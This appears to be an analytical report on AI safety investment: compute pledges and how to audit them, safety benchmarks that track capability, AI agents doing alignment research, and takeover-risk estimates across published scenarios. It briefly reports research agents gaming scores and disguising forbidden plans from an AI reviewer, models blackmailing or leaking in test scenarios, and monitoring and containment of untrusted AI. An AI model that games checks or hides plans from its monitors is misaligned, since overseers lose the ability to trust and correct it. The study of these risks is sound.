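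A company could therefore reach one-third while doing little to prevent AI takeover. With a research budget of $900 million, it would owe $300 million, and it could spend $120 million of that on reducing bias and $150 million on defences against misuse. That would leave $30 million, about 3 percent of the research budget, for preventing a loss of control.

The paper describes one-third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". That is true only if another third goes to research that is neither safety nor capabilities. If everything else went to capabilities, they would get twice as much as safety. To support a large increase, the paper argues that more computing power alone won't solve these problems and cites estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. Those are reasons to spend more, but the paper gives no calculation showing why the share should be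 a third rather than a fifth or a half.

One-third of a budget is also hard to compare with Anthropic's reported 6 percent, because the budget share includes salaries and everything listed above, while the 6 percent covers only compute and a narrower set of work.

### A legal minimum

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that the US government require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety. The government and companies would first pilot a minimum of roughly 5 to 20 percent. Under the later, stricter version, a company would have to use, for example, 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. It could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to non-profit safety groups.

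These minimums are shares of a company's current compute, unlike OpenAI's 2023 promise. If the rough estimate of 4 percent for Anthropic is right, a 5 percent minimum would hardly change its spending, while a 25 percent minimum would require about six times its present share.

The publication rule is meant to spare regulators from having to distinguish safety research from capability research, since companies could relabel capability projects as safety work. A company could still run a capability project on the required compute, but it would have to publish the results, which its competitors could then use. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work.

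The required share would start at around 5 percent, so that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish their results and code by default, with exceptions approved in advance for code that would reveal, say, a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any capability progress became public. The required share would rise to about 25 percent only once the arrangement was producing safety progress without too much capability progress.

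The main drawback of requiring companies to publish their experiments is that the research may become less useful. A company may keep its best production code and algorithms out of the experiments because competitors could copy them. Its researchers would then be studying systems that differ from the ones it runs. Stricter publication rules make cheating less attractive but make this problem worse.

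Publication also gives a company no reason to choose good safety projects. It must use the required compute, but it may still prefer to pursue capability results that make every company's models cheaper to run. A company could also publish a large amount of safety research that helps nobody, though outsiders could at least see this, which they can't now. In its own modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that using 25 percent of compute for published safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent directly for capability research. In effect, the 5 percent left for capability research would become 10.

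A company could get around the minimum for outside customers by having a customer use its models to generate training data, then buying the data back. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that compute recorded as serving customers was used for that purpose. If the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient.

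The AI Futures Project considers another design competitive with its own. Companies would keep their safety research private, and outside auditors would verify that it was safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much each company would gain from using any capability insights from that research in its frontier models, and the required minimum would be adjusted for that gain. Researchers could then work with production code without giving it to competitors. But the auditors would have to judge whether work counted as safety research, which publication was supposed to make unnecessary, and estimate the value of discoveries that the company had not yet used. Publication suits a regulator with little expertise, while the auditor design could produce more relevant research if the auditors were skilled enough to avoid being misled.

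### Donations of compute

Some pledges name an amount instead of a share. On 14 October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia promised Britain $250 million worth of computing resources over five years, or $50 million a year, as CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reported. Nvidia will provide the compute through its cloud partners in Britain for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia says most of it will support the wider British research community, with a portion for Imperial College London and two laboratories led by Oxford and University College London.

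At the rental prices Denain and Wu assumed, $50 million would keep about 1,900 to 3,800 chips running all year. That is a lot for academic researchers, but only about 7 percent of the estimated $712 million a year that Anthropic was spending on safety compute in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that AI chips have become 1.4 times more cost-effective each year. If rental prices followed that trend, the same $50 million would buy almost four times as much computation in the fifth year as in the first. A frontier developer whose compute doubled every year would have sixteen times as much by then, so the donation would still shrink relative to the developer's compute.

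The donation's purpose is less clear than its size. The Oxford-led laboratory works on AI systems that learn and adapt alongside people, and the one led by University College London explores new AI architectures. Either kind of research could make AI safer, more capable or both.

Six days earlier, eleven companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to science. Nvidia promised $1 billion, four times its British donation, and OpenAI promised $200 million, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. None of this was for safety research. The White House fact sheet omitted the delivery period, the division among agencies and the valuation method, as The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* noted. The valuation method matters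 for any donation in kind because a company can value its compute at the price it charges customers while paying much less to provide it.

### What makes a pledge checkable

A pledge to devote a share of compute to safety can be checked only if it specifies which work counts, what total the share is taken from, what period it covers and who will audit it. For example, a developer could promise to use at least 10 percent of all its chip-hours in each quarter of 2027 and 2028 for research on preventing AI systems from escaping human control, with a named outside body publishing the result every quarter. The pledge would also need a rule for counting projects that serve both safety and capabilities, and a way to convert different chips into a common unit. With quarterly figures, outsiders could spot a shortfall within months, whereas a company that pledges a four-year total can delay until the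 team that needed the compute has gone. A pledge of a fixed amount doesn't need to define a total, but it does need to state how the amount will be valued.

OpenAI's 2023 announcement named no auditor, so the public learned about the shortfall from staff and anonymous sources. At the time, departing employees risked losing their shares if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Outside recipients, such as the British universities, can more easily report that promised compute has not arrived, although they may hesitate to criticise a donor.

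OpenAI now has outside assessors who could in principle check how it divides its compute. In November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The post does not include checking compute among the tasks it describes. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from a report, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An auditor of compute working under those terms would need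 access to usage records, because otherwise it could hear the same complaints that Leike's team made in 2024 and be unable to publish them.

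## How much useful safety work does a given input buy, especially when AI systems do the research?

A developer that keeps its pledge in full has supplied only the inputs. Some of the work it funds may raise scores that would have risen anyway, and some may also speed up capability research. AI agents now make much of the remaining work far cheaper. But if people still have to check the results, agents that work a hundred times faster may do little more than triple what each researcher achieves.

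### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers usually show that safety work has succeeded with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far safety benchmarks simply measure general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice exams, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking, with a correlation of 100 percent meaning the same order and −100 percent the reverse.

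| Benchmark (higher scores are safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
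| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

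A property can be important even when the correlation is high. Repeating fewer misconceptions makes a model better, but if the next model would have improved anyway, work on the problem has achieved little. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to choose problems that will persist as models grow. Their method compares different models, so it can't show whether a particular technique made one model safer.

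The scoring formula can matter as much as the topic. Researchers use both the Brier score and the root-mean-square calibration error to judge whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, but the calibration error's correlation was only 20.1 percent.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, which are now several generations old. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Models' official R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records they labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with the same test. That second correlation had been 0.85 when the sample was nine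 models. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would have had a higher official score than five of the 21 models tested.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with more knowledge behaved worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to blackmail someone or leak information. Models that were better at following instructions were generally safer on *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers. Researchers therefore have to measure the link between safety scores and capability for each benchmark and each generation of models. The 2024 result is a count of benchmarks, not money, so it doesn't justify dismissing half of today's safety spending.

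A benchmark that is independent of capability can still miss dangerous behaviour. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour the audits missed.

### Capability spillover

Ren and colleagues point out that people prefer intelligent assistants. Training a model to satisfy its users therefore tends to make it more capable too, which is one source of capability spillover. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and they want researchers to aim to improve the balance between safety and capabilities.

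How much spillover matters depends on how much capability research the developer is already doing. The AI Futures Project assumes a spillover rate of one-fifth for published safety research, which would double capability research under its strict cap. At the same rate, a developer with 50 units of capability research and 5 of safety research would gain the equivalent of 1 extra unit of capability research, or 2 percent. So spillover is a weak reason for a company developing AI at full speed to hold back on safety research, but it is a serious problem for a rule meant to slow capabilities down.

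Spillover can also help safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that designers are more likely to include safety features that cost them less. A company under commercial pressure will readily adopt a safety technique that also improves its product, and may drop one that makes the product worse.

### Diminishing returns and steps in sequence

Doubling safety research may produce less than twice the progress, even if all of the research is well chosen. If a team tests 15 independent ideas whose quality follows a bell curve and keeps the best one, that idea will on average be about 1.7 standard deviations better than a typical idea. With 150 ideas the best will be 2.6 better, and with 1,500 it will be 3.4 better. The first tenfold increase in effort adds 0.9 standard deviations, and the second adds only 0.7.

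Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that the value of extra reliability doesn't fall off steeply. They count reliability in nines:

k = −log₁₀(1 − p),

where p is the probability of success, so 90 percent is one nine and 99 percent is two. If catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, each added nine makes them ten times rarer, and civilisation lasts ten times longer on average. But this is an argument about what a nine is worth, and says nothing about what it costs, which may rise with each one. It also relies on the danger continuing indefinitely. If there is a single dangerous period to get through, the step from one nine to two removes 9 percentage points of risk, and the step from two to three removes 0.9.

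Some research also has to happen in order, because each experiment's design depends on the results of the one before. A project that needs 30 rounds of trial and error takes 15 hours if each round takes half an hour, and 60 days if each takes two days. More staff or chips could let the team try more ideas in each round but would not shorten the rounds, so a developer that leaves itself one month could not finish the 60-day project however much it spent.

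### What a researcher's time is worth with AI help

With AI help, a company's safety work can increase even as its safety headcount falls. If a company cuts its safety team from 100 people to 60 while AI doubles what each person produces, headcount falls by 40 percent but safety work rises by 20 percent.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much AI speeds up research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the truth was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had criticised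 an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster overall, but it did not believe the pace had yet doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The index behind the claim that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development measures how much of a task the AI handles. The level below "leads" is "collaborates", where the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. Mint reported that more than 90 percent of the work had reached at least that level by August, and that none of the measured areas was fully autonomous.

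These levels don't convert directly into speed. If the 26 percent is a share of working time, and the tasks that Claude leads no longer take any human time, people are left with 74 percent of the old work and can get through about 1.35 times as much (1 ÷ 0.74). Any time saved on the collaborative tasks would add to that. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research.

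### Agents that fix alignment failures

The best direct evidence on automated safety research is an August 2026 experiment by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy, power seeking, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier results, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and send it for scoring. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed, combined over three to five benchmarks. Failing any one benchmark brought the total to zero.

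The agents found an effective method for each of the ten faults. In each case, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. General knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten faults, but the models' ability to follow detailed instructions fell for all ten, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. The samples were too small to rule out chance for any single drop. If the drops are real, these fixes reduced capability, which is the opposite of spillover.

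To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

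Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Suppose human and agent ideas were equally good on average. With about four human ideas per fault and 150 from the agents, the agents would have the best idea about 97 percent of the time and would win all seven contests about 80 percent of the time. Winning all seven is therefore weak evidence that the agents have better ideas and much better evidence that they can test far more of them, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret the result.

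AI agents can produce a large volume of research cheaply. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, excluding the cost of the chips. One researcher working for eight hours at the experiment's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200.

In a further test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This raised the model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65 percent. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet 5 was optimising directly for the audit score, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did.

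The larger limitation is that all ten faults already had good tests. Chen and colleagues say that the results may not extend to open-ended research where success is hard to judge, and that they did not check whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks. An earlier Anthropic experiment had a similar limitation. In April 2026, agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 percent of the performance lost to weak supervision, while two people recovered 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic says the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

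### The effort multiplier

The effort multiplier is the factor by which AI assistance increases the safety work done per human researcher. It depends heavily on the part of the work that AI does not speed up. Take a project that used to need 100 hours of a researcher's time, 30 of them for checking results. If AI makes the other 70 hours' work ten times faster, the project takes 30 + 7 = 37 hours, and the researcher can complete about 2.7 times as many projects. If AI makes that work a hundred times faster, the project still takes 30.7 hours and the multiplier is about 3.3. In general,

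effort multiplier = 1 / (c + (1 − c)/a),

where c is the share of the original work that people must still do at the old speed, and a is the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it in engineering, where human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

| Share that people must still do | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
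|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

These shares are invented and do not come from the experiments above, but they show why a very careful developer may gain least from AI labour. It wants people to check more of its agents' work because the agents could make subtle mistakes or deliberately mislead it. If the human share of the work is 50 percent, even infinitely fast agents would only double the developer's output.

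With AI, caution also adds proportionally more time to a project. Before AI, doubling the checks in the example would have lengthened the project by 30 percent, from 100 hours to 130. With AI doing the rest ten times faster, it lengthens the project by 81 percent, from 37 hours to 67. Skipping half the checks used to save 15 percent of the time and now saves 41 percent. A developer in a hurry therefore has a stronger reason to skip checks, and would report a higher multiplier if it did, although some of the extra work might be worthless or harmful.

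Hiring more people to check results would increase total safety work, but not the amount per researcher. To raise the multiplier, a developer has to reduce the human time needed for each result. One way is to have people check the test instead of every result. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand before approving a benchmark, and software then scored hundreds of methods on the approved benchmarks. This works only for faults that someone already knows how to test for.

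AI can also take over some of the checking. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. That is useful, but a developer that replaced its human reviewers on that evidence would be taking a large risk. An AI checker may also miss the same errors as the agents it checks, or be persuaded by them. In the August experiment, another AI model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer.

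People can also check a random sample, which works better for common faults than for rare ones. Inspecting a tenth of those 1,601 attempts would have given them about a 98 percent chance of including at least one of the 39 cases. If only one attempt had been bad, the same sample would have had a 90 percent chance of missing it. One well-hidden act of sabotage could matter more for AI takeover than dozens of lucky reruns, so sampling can replace only part of the human work.

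### When capability research speeds up too

The same agents can also do capability research. If AI triples the pace of both kinds of work, a developer will reach any given level of capability sooner, but will have done no more safety research by then than it would have without AI.

The balance between safety and capability work could also get worse. Suppose people must still do 30 percent of safety work but only 10 percent of capability work, because a faster or more accurate model is easier to recognise than a trustworthy one. If agents do the rest ten times faster, safety work grows 2.7-fold and capability work 5.3-fold, so the ratio of safety to capability work falls by about half. If they do it a hundred times faster, the ratio falls by almost two-thirds. Chen and colleagues raise a similar concern. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short, but harder failures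 may appear only over days of autonomous work. Alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

A developer could offset this by moving people and agents from capability research to safety. It would get the full benefit of the multiplier if it held capability research back while its agents worked on safety. Outsiders would need separate figures for the two kinds of research to see which way the balance is moving, but Anthropic's 26 percent covers both together. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking the balance, because existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

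## What do published scenarios of rushed and careful development assume, and what risk do they assign?

The published scenarios with figures put the risk of AI takeover at about 75 percent if companies race to build advanced AI with little safety effort. Estimates for careful development range from 7 percent, with ten years of international cooperation, to 55 percent, with regulation in the United States alone. All these figures are personal judgements, mostly from a small group of people who work together. The careful scenarios also assume more time and far more political will than the rushed ones, so the difference in estimated risk reflects much more than safety effort.

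### Early pictures of low effort

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, the researcher Holden Karnofsky describes a "minimal-dignity" future in which the communities and research fields working on existential risk from misaligned AI stop growing in size and influence, and nobody makes a highly surprising discovery. Karnofsky still sees a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding takeover. That could mean a takeover risk of 30 percent or 90 percent, so it gives little help with measuring the difference in risk between low-effort and high-effort development. His baseline also includes some effort, since existing researchers continue their work.

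*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario with two endings. According to Hamamoto's (2026) summary in *What Is AI 2040?*, AI takes over the work of building better AI in 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, follows within the year. In the race ending, competition between the United States and China leads to a loss of control, and everyone dies. In the slowdown ending, the developers make a hard reset at a crucial moment and survive.

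The two endings illustrate two levels of effort, racing and slowing down, but give no probability of takeover for either. Each ending describes only one outcome, so treating them as estimates would put the risk at 100 percent for racing and zero for slowing down, even though the same slowdown could also fail. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the slowdown ending a hail mary pass that the authors allow to succeed to show that success is possible in theory.

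### Greenblatt's plans

Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quantified the comparison in October 2025. Besides the four plans named in his title, he considers a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort on safety.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years | Extensive safety investment during a slow, controlled takeoff |
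| B | The US government | One to three years | A focused safety effort while the US is ahead |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Whatever the race allows | Getting research out of AI systems with little compute, and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Building political will |

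Takeoff is the period in which AI progresses from automating AI research to far surpassing people. A handoff is the point at which people let AI systems take over the work of keeping later systems safe. In Plans C and D, the handoff comes early because people don't have time to solve the safety problem themselves. They need to make the first AI systems they trust with this work roughly right and hope those systems do the rest well.

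Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, a difference of 68 percentage points, with the other plans in between. The corresponding cumulative hazards are 0.07 and 1.39, a ratio of about 19.

The 19-fold cut is much more sensitive to Greenblatt's estimate for Plan A than the 68-point risk difference is. If that estimate were 14 percent instead of 7, the cut would be only ninefold, but the difference would still be 61 points. Nobody can tell 7 percent from 14 percent with much confidence when the question is how well an unprecedented treaty would work, so relying on the ratio would be a mistake.

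### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a version of Plan A year by year. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

The deal begins in 2029. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their purchases and sales, and each country inspects the other's sites. All new training runs stop during this first year. By the end of it, each side is confident that the other is hiding at most about 1 percent of AI compute. Research resumes in 2030. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists four principles for this research: buy time, publish almost all research, spread AI across many companies and countries, and keep progress reversible. AI systems reach the level of top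 human experts in 2035. The governments then pause again and spend about five years on alignment before they let AI systems take over and go on to superintelligence.

In the scenario, AI systems do most of the safety work. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains how in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Nobody knows whether the expert-level systems are trustworthy, so people keep them in data centres they can't escape from and have AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Researchers first use these systems to produce others that they can trust more. They then put billions of the more trusted systems to work on alignment, for a total of tens of billions of researcher-years. People could check only a tiny fraction of the results, so the plan depends heavily on those systems being trustworthy.

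Alexander also argues that a much longer delay would be dangerous. The agreement might collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips could use them to build a dangerous system, though the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also improve every year, and once a university laboratory can train a dangerous model, neither government can verify much. On this view, extra time lowers the risk for a decade or two and then raises it.

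### Lifland's comparison of the plans

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2040*, gives the most detailed estimates in a supplement to it. He assumes that someone attempts each plan from early 2029, and gives his median estimate across the ways the attempt could go. The table takes his figures from Hamamoto, subtracts each chance of avoiding takeover from 100 percent to give the risk, and adds the cumulative hazard. The last column shows the range of odds that five *AI 2040* authors gave for each plan happening.

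| Plan in *AI 2040* | Length of takeoff | Takeover risk | Cumulative hazard | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 0.33 | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI programme | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 0.69 | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 0.80 | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead | 1.1 years | 60% | 0.92 | 10–20% |
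| D: race | 1 year | 75% | 1.39 | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

Lifland's Plan D is a race at nearly full speed in which companies still spend at least 1 percent of their resources on safety. If the rough estimate of 4 percent for Anthropic is right, it already spends several times this minimum, at least in compute. It would still fall under Plan D if it raced. Lifland therefore assigns a race with some safety work the same 75 percent risk that Greenblatt assigns to a world with almost none.

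Compared with Plan D, Plan C+ lowers the risk by 20 percentage points and cuts the cumulative hazard by a factor of about 1.7. The AI Futures Project cites this comparison as support for regulating American companies even if China does nothing. However, three-quarters of the improvement already comes with Plan C, which involves no domestic regulation. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Plan C requires a company that is ahead and whose leaders accept very large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months.

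Among these scenarios, comparing Plan D with Plan C comes closest to isolating the effect of safety effort, because neither plan has a treaty and the takeoff is only about five weeks longer under Plan C. In *AI 2040*'s story about Plan C, the companies say they can spend 20 percent of their compute on safety research and still stay ahead of China. OpenAI pledged the same share in 2023, though in Plan C it would presumably come out of current compute. So Lifland's figures suggest, very roughly, that raising safety's share of compute from 1 percent or a little more to about 20 percent, together with a short pause, lowers takeover risk from 75 to 60 percent. *AI 2040* calls Plan C better than Plan D but still bad, and expects the safety teams to be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

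Going from C to C+ adds almost five months to the takeoff but removes only 5 points of risk. If time were all that mattered, the five months should have removed far more risk than the five weeks did. Lifland is probably giving a lot of weight to how a company behaves, and his rounded guesses are probably also too coarse to support comparisons this fine.

Under Plan B, the US sabotages China's AI programme, perhaps with physical attacks, and uses the extra lead to slow down and work on safety. Lifland gives it a slightly lower takeover risk than C+, but the same 25 percent chance of a great future. The authors fear that it could lead to war, and that a government might carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown.

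The odds in the last column affect where extra effort does the most good. Lifland's risk for Plan A is 47 points below his risk for Plan D, so moving one percentage point of probability from D to A would lower the overall risk by 0.47 points. Plan D has an estimated 25 to 50 percent chance of happening, so reducing the risk within it from 75 to 74 percent would lower the overall risk by 0.25 to 0.5 points. A modest improvement in how a racing company handles safety can therefore be worth about as much as making a treaty slightly more likely. This is consistent with Greenblatt's conclusion that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

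### The 75 and 40 percent example

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave another pair of figures, this time to illustrate a legal limit on risk. Each company would have to make a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that its systems are safe enough to operate. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would then estimate the existential risk the company would create over a coming period, and regulators would take a weighted average of their estimates.

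In the example, the assessors expect a full-speed takeoff to last 1.5 years. It begins with the Automated Coder, AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They put the chance of irreversible takeover at 75 percent at full speed and around 40 percent under the safety-case regime, in which the US stays ahead of China. Cumulative hazard is about 2.7 times lower under that regime, falling from 1.39 to 0.51.

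The 40 percent largely reflects how far ahead the US is. The AI Futures Project would set the target at what the US could achieve alone if other countries did not regulate adequately. It estimates that the US leads China in raw capabilities by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China progresses partly by learning from American models and algorithms. A treaty could add years, and the target could then be much lower even without better safety techniques.

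The regime in this example looks like a form of Plan C+, yet Lifland's risk for C+ is 55 percent, 15 points higher than the August figure. One explanation is that the August figure is for a well-run regime, while Lifland's median also allows for badly run ones. The group warns that companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe, and that a badly run regime could crowd out simpler rules that are harder to game, such as minimum compute shares. The gap may roughly reflect how much competent regulators would reduce the risk. It may also be noise, since the group offered the August numbers as an example and says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

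### Testing the monthly limit

The AI Futures Project converts its 40 percent into a limit that a regulator could apply: with three frontier companies, an average of roughly 1 percent existential risk per company per month. The figure follows if the companies share the cumulative hazard equally for 18 months:

0.51 ÷ (3 × 18) ≈ 0.0095, or about 0.95 percent a month.

But 18 months is how long the takeoff lasts at full speed, and the purpose of the regime is to slow it down. Suppose that the takeoff lasts 30 months, because the companies use the year that China would need to catch up. The same total risk then allows only

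0.51 ÷ (3 × 30) ≈ 0.0057, or about 0.57 percent a month.

If regulators kept each company's limit at 1 percent a month and all three companies used it in full for 30 months, the total risk would be about 60 percent instead of 40. A monthly limit caps the total only if it accounts for how long the dangerous period lasts and how many companies there are. With six companies and 18 months, each company's limit would have to be about 0.47 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent.

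By the same calculation, each company incurs a risk of about 2.5 percent a month at full speed. For the total risk to be 40 percent over 30 months, each would have to cut its monthly risk by a factor of about 4.5. The cumulative hazard would fall by a factor of only 2.7 because the exposure would last a year longer.

All of this assumes that the risk is spread evenly across the months. The group expects the early months of a takeoff to be safer than the later ones, so it would set the maximum for a single month above the average. The companies would use up most of the permitted risk near the end, when their systems are most capable and the assessors have the least experience with them.

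The AI Futures Project compares its risk limit for a single AI company, 1 percent a month, with aviation's. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a "catastrophic failure condition" per flight hour. One percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, which is roughly 14,000 times higher. The project itself says that the harm, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and possibly its extinction, is also incomparably worse. It defends the limit only as better than what would otherwise happen, and thinks even 1 percent might be extremely difficult to achieve.

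Aviation engineers can also test parts until they break and learn from past accidents. Assessors of takeover risk have no such record of tests and accidents. METR's existing risk report on AI companies, which the group mentions as a forerunner, contains no numerical risk estimates. Two careful assessors could easily estimate the same company's risk at 0.3 percent and 3 percent, far below and far above the limit, and no test would settle which was right.

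They would also need to agree on when a takeover has happened. A late criterion, such as a billion deaths, might be met long after governments had lost the power to intervene. An early one, such as a chief executive being unable to shut down the company's own data centre, leaves time to respond but is harder to agree on. Because more events satisfy the early criterion, the same company could exceed a 1 percent limit under that criterion and comply under the late one.

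### How independent the figures are

Four sources give a figure of 75 percent for rushed development: Greenblatt for Plan E, Lifland for Plan D, the AI Futures Project for a full-speed takeoff, and Gan, who calibrated his formal model to the group's example. This is much weaker evidence than four separate estimates would be, because Greenblatt and Lifland co-wrote *AI 2040* with four others and Gan took his number from their group. Colleagues who have discussed a question for years can easily share the same mistake.

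Greenblatt and Lifland's estimates also diverge at the careful end of the range. For an international slowdown, Greenblatt puts the risk at 7 percent and Lifland puts it at 28 percent, which is about 4.5 times as high in cumulative hazard. This difference between two co-authors on one kind of plan is larger than the 2.7-fold effect of the safety-case regime in their group's example.

Greenblatt and Lifland may be answering different questions, which could explain much of the gap between their numbers. Greenblatt's Plan A has ten years for safety work, while Lifland's takeoff lasts about six, and Lifland includes attempts that go badly. Because of these differences, a reader cannot average the two numbers, or pair one author's figure for racing with another's figure for a treaty.

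### What the gaps leave mixed together

Greenblatt's 68 points combine the effects of safety spending, ten years of time and cooperation between governments. The governments' willingness to act probably matters most, because the other two depend on it. A company with rivals close behind can't take ten years, whatever share of its compute goes to safety. A treaty would lower the risk somewhat even if researchers learned nothing from the extra time, since it would remove the pressure to deploy a model that had just failed a test.

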